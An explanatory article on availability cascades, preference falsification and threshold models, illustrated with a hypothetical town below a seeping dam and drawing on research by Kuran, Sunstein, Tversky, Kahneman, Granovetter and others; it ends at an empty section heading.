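# Availability cascades and preference falsification in public beliefs about risk

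## What availability cascades and preference falsification are

Most people cannot measure for themselves how dangerous a waste dump, a food additive or a new technology is. They rely on what others say, and others do not always say what they think. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have described two ways in which public talk about a danger can stop reflecting how serious the danger is. One is that each worried remark can make another more likely. The other is that people can keep their views to themselves for fear of how others will react, sometimes for years, until many of them speak at once.

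### One dam, told twice

A hypothetical town of a few thousand people lies below an old earth dam. The lake behind the dam attracts summer visitors. One spring a wet patch appears on the dam's outer face. All earth dams seep a little, mostly without harm, but seepage also comes before some collapses. Nobody in town has the training to tell whether this seepage is dangerous.

Suppose the local paper prints a photograph of the patch. A woman who walks her dog there says in the bakery that the dam is failing. Two customers who have never looked at it go home worried because she seems to know. A father with a child at the school below the dam hears the story from three people in one day and decides they can't all be wrong, though all three got it from the bakery. A shopkeeper thinks the fear is silly, but when a neighbor brings a petition calling the dam unsafe and asking the council to drain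 the lake, he signs because he doesn't want to be known for refusing. His signature helps persuade the next household. By June the dam comes up in every conversation, anyone can picture the flood, and the few remaining doubters have stopped bringing up their doubts. The council votes to drain the lake, though nobody has tested the dam.

Now suppose the newspaper prints nothing. Most families live off the lake. A waitress says at work that the wet patch bothers her, and her manager asks whether she would like to see the hotel close, so she does not mention it again. Her neighbor worries too, but he hears nobody else bring it up and concludes that he is the only one. Three summers later, a retired engineer with no job to lose says at the town meeting that the dam frightens her. A former colleague says the same, then the waitress, then half the room, and within a week people who had seemed content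 are demanding an inspection. The council thinks people have suddenly changed their minds, but hardly anyone has, and again nobody has tested the dam.

### How alarm feeds on itself

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples of it come to mind, so a flood seems more likely in a town where everybody talks about floods. Psychologists call this shortcut the *availability heuristic*. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, gave the example of someone who estimates a community's divorce rate by recalling divorces among acquaintances. The shortcut usually works well because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as a newspaper photograph, makes an example easy to recall.

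The father at the school took up a belief because others seemed to hold it. When many people do this in turn, they form an *informational cascade*. Each new believer looks like further evidence to the next person, but adds little because they haven't checked the claim themselves. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose article *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) gave the subject its name, see nothing irrational in joining such a cascade. Someone who cannot read a seepage report can reasonably rely on neighbors who may know more. But through such reasonable steps, a whole town can become confident in a belief that rests on one remark in a bakery. Because the belief has so little support, a small shock may overturn it.

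The shopkeeper did not believe this, but he signed to keep his neighbor's good opinion. A *reputational cascade* forms when people voice a belief, or stay silent, to win approval or avoid blame, which increases the pressure on the next person. This pressure can make people act calm as well as alarmed. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a reader who is convinced that a danger is real but pretends to be untroubled, because a prominent newspaper columnist who dismisses the danger could damage her career. The waitress at the hotel is in a similar position.

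In most real cases, people both learn from one another and protect their reputations. An *availability cascade* combines these processes. It is the self-reinforcing spread of a belief, driven by its growing presence in public talk and by pressure to go along with it. Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with four people. A and B suggest that a site is dangerously contaminated. C is not convinced, but agrees aloud so as not to seem stupid or callous. D then hears three alarmed voices and becomes alarmed herself, though she would have felt safe had she known of C's doubts. C's pretense has led D to a sincere belief, which she will now pass on. As doubts drop out of conversation, the remaining doubters find it harder to trust their own judgment.

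A cascade of any of these types can stay within one neighborhood, profession or circle of activists. An *availability entrepreneur* is a person or group that tries to start or steer an availability cascade, as the neighbor with the petition may be doing. Kuran and Sunstein use the term neutrally, applying it both to people who, on behalf of corporations, publicize huge damages awards and to environmental organizations that publicize disasters. They allow that the motives may be selfish, altruistic or mixed.

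### How opinions stay hidden

Describing the silent town requires different terms. *Private opinion* is what people would say with nothing at stake, and *public opinion* is what they say when others can hear. (In everyday speech, "public opinion" means whatever people in general think, which blurs this distinction.) A private opinion need not be secret from everyone. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, treat total privacy as a modeler's idealization, because people who hide a view from society often voice it to people who are close to them or share their views. The waitress, for example, may well talk to her sister about the dam every evening.

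*Preference falsification* is expressing in public a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. Outright lying is the extreme form, and Kuran and Sunstein count staying silent about a doubt or exaggerating one's enthusiasm among the milder ones. They do not use the term as a criticism. A novice who goes along with the experts at a meeting for fear of looking foolish is falsifying a preference, and this may make the meeting better.

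Whether people keep hiding a view depends on their *thresholds*. A person's threshold is the share of others who must already be speaking before that person will speak too. The retired engineer's threshold was zero. Her colleague needed to hear one person speak, and the waitress needed to hear a couple more. If thresholds are spaced closely enough, one speaker can set off a *preference cascade*, in which people quickly reveal a view they had hidden, each making it safer for the next person to speak.

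The waitress's neighbor made a separate mistake by taking everyone's silence for contentment. If most of the town's worried people did the same, the town was in *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group wrongly think that most others disagree with them. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a research review, traces the idea to the social psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s. Allport's student Daniel Katz surveyed American college students and found that most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. These members kept voting to exclude minorities because they believed the other members objected.

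Writers often confuse pluralistic ignorance with preference falsification. Ross and Wang argue for keeping them apart, using the example of student drinking. Students who overestimate how much their classmates drink may drink more themselves without ever misstating an opinion, or even having one about how much students ought to drink. Someone who falsifies a preference knows that she says different things in different company. Ross and Wang associate falsified support with sudden collapse, while a misperception usually fades slowly unless a credible source corrects it for nearly everyone at once. In the town below the dam, the waitress is falsifying her preference, and her neighbor is misjudging what others think.

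The engineer changed what was *common knowledge* by speaking in a full hall. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Before the meeting, every adult in town might have noticed the wet patch, and many might have guessed that others were uneasy, but none of them could be sure. Afterwards, everyone present knew that everyone else had heard the worry too. Anonymous letters with the same words in every mailbox would not have done this, because each reader would have wondered who else had received one.

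### From politics to risk

Kuran came to the subject through politics, while working at the University of Southern California. In *Chameleon voters and public choice*, Kuran (1987) modeled people who must take sides publicly under pressure from organized groups, and concluded that a policy few people favor in private can win strong public support. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) applied the idea to the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. He argued that people who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a minor event can bring down a regime that had seemed unshakeable, surprising even the revolution's leaders. In both papers, a person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot.

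Timur Kuran developed the theory at length in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). The book defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference", a definition that Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* reproduces. In *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Eric Rasmusen (1996) put it among the books that exist to give one big idea the emphasis it needs, though the idea can be stated in very few words.

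A preference is something a person wants, but whether a dam will fail is a question of fact, so the theory of preference falsification does not obviously apply to beliefs about risk. To extend it, Kuran and Sunstein distinguish a person's risk judgment (how large the danger is) from the person's preferences about which risks to bear and what the authorities should do. Each has a private and a public version, and pressure can make the two differ. Misstating what one believes or knows, rather than what one wants, is called *knowledge falsification*, a concept already present in the 1995 book. By signing the petition, the shopkeeper misstated both a belief and a preference, since the petition made a claim about the dam and a demand about the lake.

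People face social pressure over what they say about a risk as well as over what they want done about it. In a frightened town, "the dam is probably fine" sounds like "I don't care about your children", and neighbors treat the speaker as they would if he had opposed the petition. Kuran and Sunstein describe the same thing in the American scares they studied, where a call for more scientific study could be seen as an attempt to shield polluters.

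In one respect, the theory has to cover more when applied to risk than when applied to politics. An insincere demand to drain the lake mainly adds to the pressure on other people, but an insincere claim that the dam is failing also misinforms them. Because people's beliefs about the dam largely determine what they want done about it, the false claim can eventually lead them to make sincere demands. The 1999 article combined Kuran's account of reputational pressure with Tversky and Kahneman's account of judgment and economic work on informational cascades, most of it from the 1990s. It applied the result to three scares: a chemical dump at Love Canal, the apple spray Alar and the loss of TWA Flight 800.

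### Four positions a person can be in

Two questions place anyone in the town. Is the person worried in private? Does the person voice worry in public?

| | Voices worry in public | Does not voice worry in public |
|---|---|---|
| **Worried in private** | *Open worry*: the engineer at the meeting | *Hidden worry*: the waitress after her manager's remark |
| **Not worried in private** | *Feigned worry*: the shopkeeper signing the petition | *Calm*: a resident who thinks the dam is sound and does not pretend otherwise |

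Some residents who believe the dam is sound say so, while others have learned to keep quiet. The quiet residents are hiding their doubts about the alarm, and anyone who counts only alarmed voices will miss the difference.

Each type of cascade moves people between different cells of the table. An informational cascade of alarm changes people's private opinions, moving them from calm to open worry. A reputational cascade changes only what people say, moving them from calm to feigned worry in the alarmed town and from open to hidden worry in the silent one. A preference cascade moves people from hidden to open worry, usually quickly.

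Public talk can badly mislead an onlooker about how many people are worried, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of every 100 adults in the alarmed town, 45 are openly worried, 30 are feigning worry and 25 are calm. In the silent town, before the meeting, 3 are openly worried, 57 are hiding their worry and 40 are calm. A visitor hears 75 people express alarm in the first town and 3 in the second, and will naturally think the first is more frightened. But 60 people in the silent town are privately worried, compared with 45 in the alarmed town.

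The private figures don't show how safe the dam is either, since none of those 200 people has examined it. A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, because it depends on what people hear from each other and how they fear others will react. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that outside checks sometimes bring a belief closer to the facts, but the cascade itself does not provide those checks. Their cases are mostly alarms that they consider needless. They also credit campaigners with forcing debate on neglected problems, and they note that the same process can reduce concern about very serious dangers, leading to large numbers of early deaths.

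## How repeated talk makes a danger seem more likely

In the town below the dam, the newspaper's photograph of the wet patch made a flood easy to picture, so people thought one was more likely and talked about it. When a whole town is talking about its dam, an editor sends the photographer back, and the new pictures can start the cycle again even if the patch hasn't grown.

Repeated talk can make even a hypothetical danger seem more likely. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes what happened after leading researchers in recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another) told the public about a remote risk of contamination from newly created organisms. At first people praised the scientists for their sense of responsibility. Then speculation grew, and scarier scenarios got wider publicity. Many people in the debate forgot that the danger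 was hypothetical, and some vilified the scientists who had raised it. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to remember and imagine, and therefore make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence.

News coverage of dangers is out of proportion to the deaths they cause. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares fifteen causes of death in the United States in 2023 by their share of deaths and their share of articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism made up more than half of the coverage, and homicide's share of *New York Times* coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. The three outlets differ in politics but gave each cause a similar share of coverage.

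Our World in Data attributes the gap in coverage to readers as well as editors. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each day, whereas each murder has a name and a story. Readers click on the murder, and outlets that depend on attention publish more murder stories. The article cites work by Calvin Isch, a communication researcher, who found that changes in death rates account for only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage, so a danger can fill the news for months without having grown.

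### Recalling and counting

Coverage can change a judgment of risk in this way only if people can sense how easily examples come to mind and then mistake that ease for frequency. Tversky and Kahneman tested both conditions. For the first, they gave 28 students the names of categories, such as flowers or Russian novelists, and seven seconds to guess how many members they could list in two minutes. The guesses closely tracked the numbers students actually listed (the correlation was 0.93, where 1 is perfect), so people can quickly tell how much they will be able to recall.

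People can misjudge how common something is because examples of it come to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter. But words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, and 105 of the 152 people said most of the letters appear more often first. The typical estimate was that a letter appears first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

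Another of their experiments is closer to the effect of news coverage. Volunteers listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some recordings had the names of 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and on others the sexes were reversed. People who tried to write down the names remembered, on average, 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. A separate group of 99 people said whether they had heard more men's or women's names, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names. Each name was read only once, but some were easier to recall because of publicity unrelated to the recording.

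Tversky and Kahneman, reviewing other people's memory experiments, noted that people judge a word more frequent if its repetitions are spread out instead of bunched together, and if they have spoken it aloud instead of reading it silently. A danger that neighbors discuss every few days for a month meets both conditions. None of these experiments involved danger, though, and people have more reason to judge the chance of a flood accurately than the frequency of a letter.

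### Judging what kills people

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied judgments about real hazards in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They drew 106 pairs from a list of 41 causes of death and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and how many times more. People generally chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many as the other, but they made some large errors. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes, and the students' average answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about twenty times as many.

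Other students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause directly. They guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, an error that may have little to do with publicity. But they also guessed higher for tornadoes, floods and homicide than for undramatic causes of similar frequency, and lower for diabetes, asthma and stroke.

The researchers suspected that newspaper coverage had influenced the students' estimates. They went through every issue of the local daily in Eugene, Oregon, for alternate months of 1975, 184 days in all. Nineteen of the 41 causes of death never appeared, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. The newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide killed more people. Of the eight measures the researchers tried, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper was the best single predictor of which causes the students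 overrated or underrated in their direct estimates.

Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that vividness, memory and publicity distort such judgments and asked them not to let this happen, but the students did no better than people who had received no warning. The researchers then showed students the mistaken answers of an earlier group and invited them to do better. Students who also got an explanation of the likely causes improved on 53.8% of the answers, compared with 52.4% for those who did not. If these results hold in general, warning a frightened town about the availability heuristic will achieve very little.

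In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed up the evidence from one local paper by studying two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Slovic and colleagues report that both papers had the same slant. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Diseases also killed almost a hundred times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide, and these were more than twice as long. With true death rates held constant, coverage correlated with people's estimates of deaths from each cause at 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other.

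These numbers are very high, but they do not show that the newspapers caused the errors. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people's opinions about what matters may shape what journalists write and that research on journalism has examples of influence in both directions. Influence also runs both ways in the loop, so data from a single point in time can't distinguish it from a newspaper following its readers.

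Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, raised a much bigger doubt about the original 1978 study. He searched 816 articles for repetitions of that work and found two other studies, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage. He divided the causes of death into dramatic and undramatic ones, using the earlier researchers' descriptions, and compared each cause's rank in the statistics with its rank in the media and in people's estimates. The media overplayed dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people overestimated them only in the American data from the 1970s. The combined results were about seven times more likely if people misjudge dramatic and undramatic deaths alike than if they do not.

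In all three countries, people's estimates were predicted by the number of cases they could recall among their relatives, friends and acquaintances. This is still availability, since people were judging by remembered examples, but they seem to have given much less weight to examples from the news. So the best-known evidence that sensational coverage distorts beliefs about risk is weaker than textbooks suggest.

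Pachur's findings weaken the case for availability cascades, but only to a limited extent. He studied estimates of how often various causes kill people, and he grants that coverage may still affect how worried people feel. Lichtenstein and colleagues had also left obscure causes of death off their list. Nearly everyone knows someone who has had cancer, but hardly anyone knows a victim of a leaking chemical dump or an escaped laboratory organism. For dangers like these, talk and coverage may be a person's only source of examples. Pachur's comparison does not test whether people discount the news when they have nothing else to go on.

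### Is it the number of examples or the ease?

In the experiment with famous names, people recalled more of the famous names and presumably recalled them more easily, so either the number or the ease could have driven their answers. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) separated the two in *Ease of retrieval as information*. They asked some people to recall six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, and others to recall twelve, which is hard. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, as if they had reasoned that an assertive person wouldn't find the task so difficult.

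In a further experiment, the researchers offered people distracting music as another explanation for the difficulty of recalling examples. According to Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), these people went by the number of examples they had recalled, so twelve examples now made them feel more assertive than six did. *The availability heuristic revisited* reports a later experiment that used the same method with 28 undergraduates who were estimating frequencies. They gave the lowest estimates when they believed that something irrelevant had helped them remember, and the highest when they believed that something had hindered them.

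Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 142 papers that asked people for either a few examples or many. Such a pool can be biased if researchers don't publish their failures. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critic's blog post, argues that most failures went unreported. It also describes a project that repeated twelve experiments with a large representative sample of Americans. All of them worked except the assertiveness experiment from *Ease of retrieval as information*. Groncki and colleagues (2021) ran four studies, including a repetition of that experiment with 661 people. In three of the four, people found the longer task harder, as expected, but there was no evidence that this changed how assertive they thought they were.

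The theory of cascades does not depend on whether people judge a risk by how many examples they can recall or by how easily they recall them. In a town that talks constantly about the dam, frightening examples are both numerous and easy to recall, so the two accounts predict the same thing. Their predictions differ when people have to work to think of examples. If the 1991 result is sound, a campaigner who asks an audience to think of a dozen ways the dam could fail may leave people calmer than one who asks for three.

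### When sensible people copy each other

Besides research on individual memory, Kuran and Sunstein drew on economists' work on what happens when people who reason well learn from each other's choices. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the best-known model in 1992, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A simplified version of it applies to the town.

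Suppose the dam is, at the start, equally likely to be failing or sound. Residents speak one at a time. Each has a private hint that is right two times in three and has heard what earlier speakers said, but not their hints. Everyone weighs the evidence correctly and says whichever is more likely. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own hint.

Suppose people take turns saying whether a danger is real, and each has a private hint that is right two times in three. Each hint doubles the odds of the view it supports. The first speaker has nothing else to go on and reports their hint. If the second speaker's hint disagrees, the two cancel out and the second speaker reports their own, so listeners can still work out what it was. Once one view leads by two, the next speaker's hint can't outweigh that lead, so they repeat the leading view whatever their hint was, and listeners can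 no longer work it out.

| What the person has heard | Own hint | Odds that the dam is failing | What the person says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Failing | 2 to 1 | "Failing" |
| One "failing" | Sound | Even | "Sound" |
| Two "failing" | Failing | 8 to 1 | "Failing" |
| Two "failing" | Sound | 2 to 1 | "Failing" |
| Nine "failing" | Sound | 2 to 1 | "Failing" |

The third speaker in a row says "failing" whatever the hint was, so the fourth learns nothing from the remark and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of every later speaker.

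The town has a one in five chance of settling on the wrong answer, which can be worked out by taking the speakers in pairs, starting from a level score. Both hints are right with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and the town settles on the truth. Both are wrong with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and it settles on the mistake. In the remaining 4/9 of cases the hints disagree, the score is level again, and the same odds apply to the next pair. Eventually a pair agrees, and it is four times as likely to agree on the truth as on the mistake. The cascade usually starts early, after an average of 3.6 people have spoken.

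A visitor hears ten residents in a row say that the dam is failing. If each had spoken only from a private hint, the odds that they were right would be 2 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1,024 to 1. But everyone from the third speaker on was copying, so only the first two added evidence. The true odds are 4 to 1, and they would be the same after a thousand speakers. A hundred residents speaking in turn go wrong one time in five, but if they wrote their hints on slips of paper and counted them, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

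A cascade like this breaks easily. Suppose an inspector whose tests are right nine times in ten reports that the dam is sound. The report favors "sound" by 9 to 1, which outweighs the town's 4 to 1 for "failing", so the next speaker will say "sound" even if that person's own hint was "failing". Before the inspection, an outside observer could not tell a false alarm from a true one.

### What availability adds to the copying

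The people in this model know that others copy, so they understand that the tenth endorsement adds nothing to the second. Their confidence stops rising at odds of 4 to 1, no matter how many more people join in. They would also give no extra weight to a claim because a neighbor repeated it.

Real people who judge by what comes to mind have no such ceiling on their confidence. Each time the father at the school heard the bakery story, he could picture the flood a little more easily, even if he never considered whether his neighbors had any evidence. In the model's terms, he treats each repetition as a new hint, so his confidence can keep growing long after he has stopped receiving new information. Availability also lets one vocal person have the effect of many, which helps explain why an availability entrepreneur repeats a message that everyone has already heard.

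Talk may even change what people take to be their own evidence. Tversky and Kahneman discuss experiments in which the psychologist Loren Chapman showed people pairs of words, each equally often, after warning them that they would have to report how often each pair had appeared. People still remembered seeing "lion" with "tiger" more often than "lion" with "eggs". In later experiments, untrained judges who read invented patient records reported links between symptoms and drawings that the records did not contain, even when the true relation was the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman attributed these errors to availability, because people who strongly associate two things tend to conclude that they have often occurred together. A resident who has heard all spring that damp ground means a failing dam may therefore start to notice damp ground more often.

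### How reactions spread beyond the danger

Memory and copying don't explain what a scare does once people act on it. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to describe the whole process, using a metaphor from communications engineering. An accident, or a report about one, gives off signals that pass through what they called amplification stations: scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station can strengthen or weaken the signal by choosing what to pass on, what to stress and what judgment to attach.

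People then stop buying a product, move house or demand new rules, and these responses do their own harm or good. House prices fall near the dam, the hotel loses its summer trade, and insurers raise their rates. The effects spread from the people next to the hazard to the company responsible, then to its whole industry and perhaps to similar technologies. Newspapers cover these effects as new events, which keeps the loop going with real news even if the original danger was not real.

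The framework covers signals that weaken as well as those that strengthen, so it applies to both the silent town and the alarmed one. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, adds a reason why the same signal can grow in one group and die out in another. People's existing leanings, cultural and otherwise, partly determine what comes readily to mind, so groups and whole nations can fear different things.

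As a theory, though, the framework is loose, because it lists the places where concern can grow or shrink but does not predict which will happen. The metaphor also depends on knowing the original strength of the signal, so nobody can say that the public has amplified a danger without an independent measure of how big the danger was.

### Why concern levels off

Loewenstein and Mather (1990), in *Dynamic Processes in Risk Perception*, used graphs and statistical analysis to compare public concern about nine social problems with the problems' actual severity over time. Concern tracked severity accurately for some problems but not for others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk about a danger always leads to more talk without limit. If it did, concern would keep rising after a problem had stopped getting worse, and would track severity accurately only by chance.

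A feedback loop can amplify talk about a danger without growing indefinitely. Suppose a newspaper story prompts 100 remarks about the dam, and every 10 remarks prompt 8 more. The remarks then come in waves of 100, 80, 64 and so on, and total 500 before dying out, five times as many as the story prompted directly. If every 10 remarks prompted 12, the waves would grow until the town ran out of people who hadn't already heard. To explain a scare, we therefore need to know what raises or lowers the number of new remarks that each remark prompts.

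Perceived risk falls when there is nothing new to report, as when a dam looks the same as it did last week, and when people forget. Slovic and colleagues cite evidence that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after a quake and then fall steadily as memories fade. Direct experience may also limit perceived risk, if people do trust their own circle over the news, as Pachur found. People's beliefs also reflect the actual risk to some extent. The people Lichtenstein and colleagues tested made mistakes about stroke and tornadoes, but their estimates followed the real death rates more closely than newspaper coverage did.

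Crime coverage does not go stale, because every murder is a new story with a new victim. Our World in Data notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than a year earlier, although crime fell a great deal over that period. It also cites a 2024 survey in which 33% of those who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, against 10% of those who rarely did. Some of that gap must exist because people in dangerous neighborhoods have more reason to follow crime news. The Gallup results are harder to explain this way, because Gallup asked about a trend, and most people got its direction wrong for decades.

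People can also worry too little about a danger. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s and found them "very much prisoners of their experience". The worst flood they had recently lived through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. They had trouble imagining a flood that had never happened.

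## Why people hide their opinions and how hidden dissent surfaces

A worried remark makes another more likely, but somebody has to speak first. In the silent town below the dam, worried people kept quiet because speaking would have harmed them in some way, and how much it harmed each person depended on how many others were speaking.

### What a person weighs before speaking

Kuran's model starts with one person deciding what to say, such as a waitress worried about an unsafe dam. She weighs three kinds of payoff, which Kuran calls intrinsic, reputational and expressive utility in his 1995 book. The intrinsic payoff comes from the outcome, such as sleeping better if the council repairs the dam. The reputational payoff comes from other people, such as the manager who decides whether to keep her on. The expressive payoff comes from speaking her mind, and she gives it up when she pretends to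 hold a different opinion.

In a large group, the intrinsic payoff has almost no effect on whether a person speaks, because the government will do much the same thing either way. Kuran therefore left this payoff out of his 1989 model. The simplification fits a country better than a committee of five, where one honest remark can decide the outcome.

Concern for reputation can therefore conflict with honesty. Kuran and Sunstein compare approval to a subsidy and disapproval to a tax, and they note that the tax need not come from a majority. Five people who insist that failing to recycle a can is a horrible crime against future generations may exert more pressure than fifty who are mildly concerned. People approve or disapprove of opinions because they take them as clues to character. *Acceptable Discourse* models this by assuming that a person's opinions reveal something about their values and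 that people want others to think well of their values.

Some people hide their opinions before anyone has pressured them to. Kuran and Sunstein describe an official who thinks a waste spill is harmless but tempers that opinion in public, so that she can't be called weak on the environment if the spill later looks serious. They call this reputational insurance. Other people hide a view to avoid a long argument. In a frightened town, for example, someone who suggests waiting before draining a lake has to explain why, while someone who wants to drain it right away does not.

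The expressive payoff explains why people don't simply follow the crowd. In 1974, the economist Gordon Tullock modeled revolutions as if people joined whichever side rewarded them more, whatever they privately thought. Kuran replied that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once in 1978, and that some stood by him at great risk even after he had fallen. Those who liked him most found it hardest to denounce him. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that people dislike falsifying their preferences, though how much it bothers them varies from person to person.

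### From payoffs to a threshold

An example with invented numbers illustrates how these payoffs produce a threshold. Suppose that everyone in a country publicly either backs the government or opposes it. Belonging to a camp is worth 10 points if everyone else is in it and proportionately less if fewer people are, so belonging to a camp with a fifth of the people is worth 2 points. A woman who privately opposes the government loses 6 points of self-respect by pretending to back it.

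When nobody else opposes the government, she gets 10 − 6 = 4 points for backing it and nothing for opposing it, so she pretends to support it. When 20% of the others oppose it, she gets 8 − 6 = 2 points for backing it and 2 for opposing it. If she breaks the tie in favor of honesty, she opposes it openly, so her threshold is 20%.

Someone with no private view would switch at 50%. Each point of burden from pretending lowers the threshold by five percentage points for an opponent of the government and raises it by five for a supporter.

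| Private view of the government | Points lost by pretending | Threshold for opposing it in public |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 10 | 0% |
| Against | 6 | 20% |
| Against | 2 | 40% |
| No view | 0 | 50% |
| In favor | 6 | 80% |
| In favor | 10 | 100% |

Thresholds can move without anyone changing their mind. If the government hands out jobs or frightens people, so that universal loyalty is worth 14 points instead of 10, the woman's threshold rises from 20% to 33%. Even the boldest person in the table now waits for 17% of the others to speak first, so nobody speaks.

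The sociologist Mark Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from Thomas Schelling's models of how neighborhoods become segregated, and applied it to riots, among other things, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A threshold describes when people act, not what they think is right. Granovetter cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to break the law. Their thresholds for stealing cars were low anyway, because a boy who admitted his reluctance would have lost face.

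In Granovetter's best-known illustration, 100 people are milling around a square. One will riot unprompted, one will riot if one other person does, one if two others do, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the next joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, the window still breaks, but nobody follows. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold for joining.

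He also showed that chance alone can produce such differences within one city. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with those same evenly spread thresholds, more than half will end with no rioters or just one, because they happen to lack someone with one of the lowest thresholds. Another crowd from the same population, with the same grievances, may riot on a large scale.

### Ten people, two stable outcomes

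Kuran applied thresholds to hidden political opposition in *Now out of Never* (1991). He imagined ten people whose thresholds for publicly opposing their government are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. Only the person at 0 speaks out, because 10% opposition is not enough for anyone else to join, and the country looks calm.

Then one of the two people at 20 has an unpleasant encounter at a government office, and her threshold falls to 10. She now joins the one person already speaking. Two speakers make up 20% of the group, which brings in the other person at 20. Three speakers bring in the person at 30, and so on until the number of speakers has grown from one to nine. Only the person at 100 stays silent.

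The same shock might have had almost no effect. If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the second speaker would have brought the share speaking out to 20%, and no one else would have joined.

| Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Speakers at first | Speakers in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 | 9 |
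| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 | 9 |

The last row has the same thresholds as the top one. Suppose the woman's anger passes once nine people are speaking, and her threshold goes back to 20. Nobody falls silent, because enough people are still speaking to meet each speaker's threshold. These ten people can therefore settle at one speaker or at nine with the same private opinions, depending only on what happened earlier. Schelling had reached a similar result with his own models, and *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes the existence of several resting points as his main finding.

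Kuran did not say what the ten people privately want, but the points in the earlier table imply that anyone with a threshold below 50% dislikes the government and anyone with a threshold above 50% likes it. By that measure, five of the ten dislike the government, four like it and one has no view. Before the turn, only one of the five opponents speaks out. Afterwards, nine people denounce the government, though only five dislike it.

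This overshoot helps explain why the winners of revolutions so often turn on their own supporters, which Kuran found puzzling. After 1979 Iran's new government executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had marched against the Shah when marching was dangerous. Kuran suggests that revolutionary leaders, having just watched one regime lose its support, suspect that much of their own is just as insincere.

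His 1989 paper applies the same logic to a whole population. In one of its cases, public opposition can rest at zero or at 80%, with a tipping point at 50%. Opposition shrinks to nothing if people expect it to be below half, and grows to 80% if they expect it to be above half. In another case the tipping point is only 20%, and beyond it opposition grows until it is unanimous. Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" by subtracting the push needed to start the jump from the size of the jump, which gives 0.3 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The two societies look equally calm because nobody in either is protesting.

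More discontent does not necessarily bring hidden opposition into the open. In another case, a fifth of the population wants the opposition's program as strongly as anyone can, yet public opposition stays at zero because none of them will go first. Kuran cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960, by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, that found no correlation between collective violence and hardship. A person's threshold for publicly joining the opposition may change because of a grievance, but it may equally change because the government has lost the will to punish dissent.

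### How silence keeps itself going

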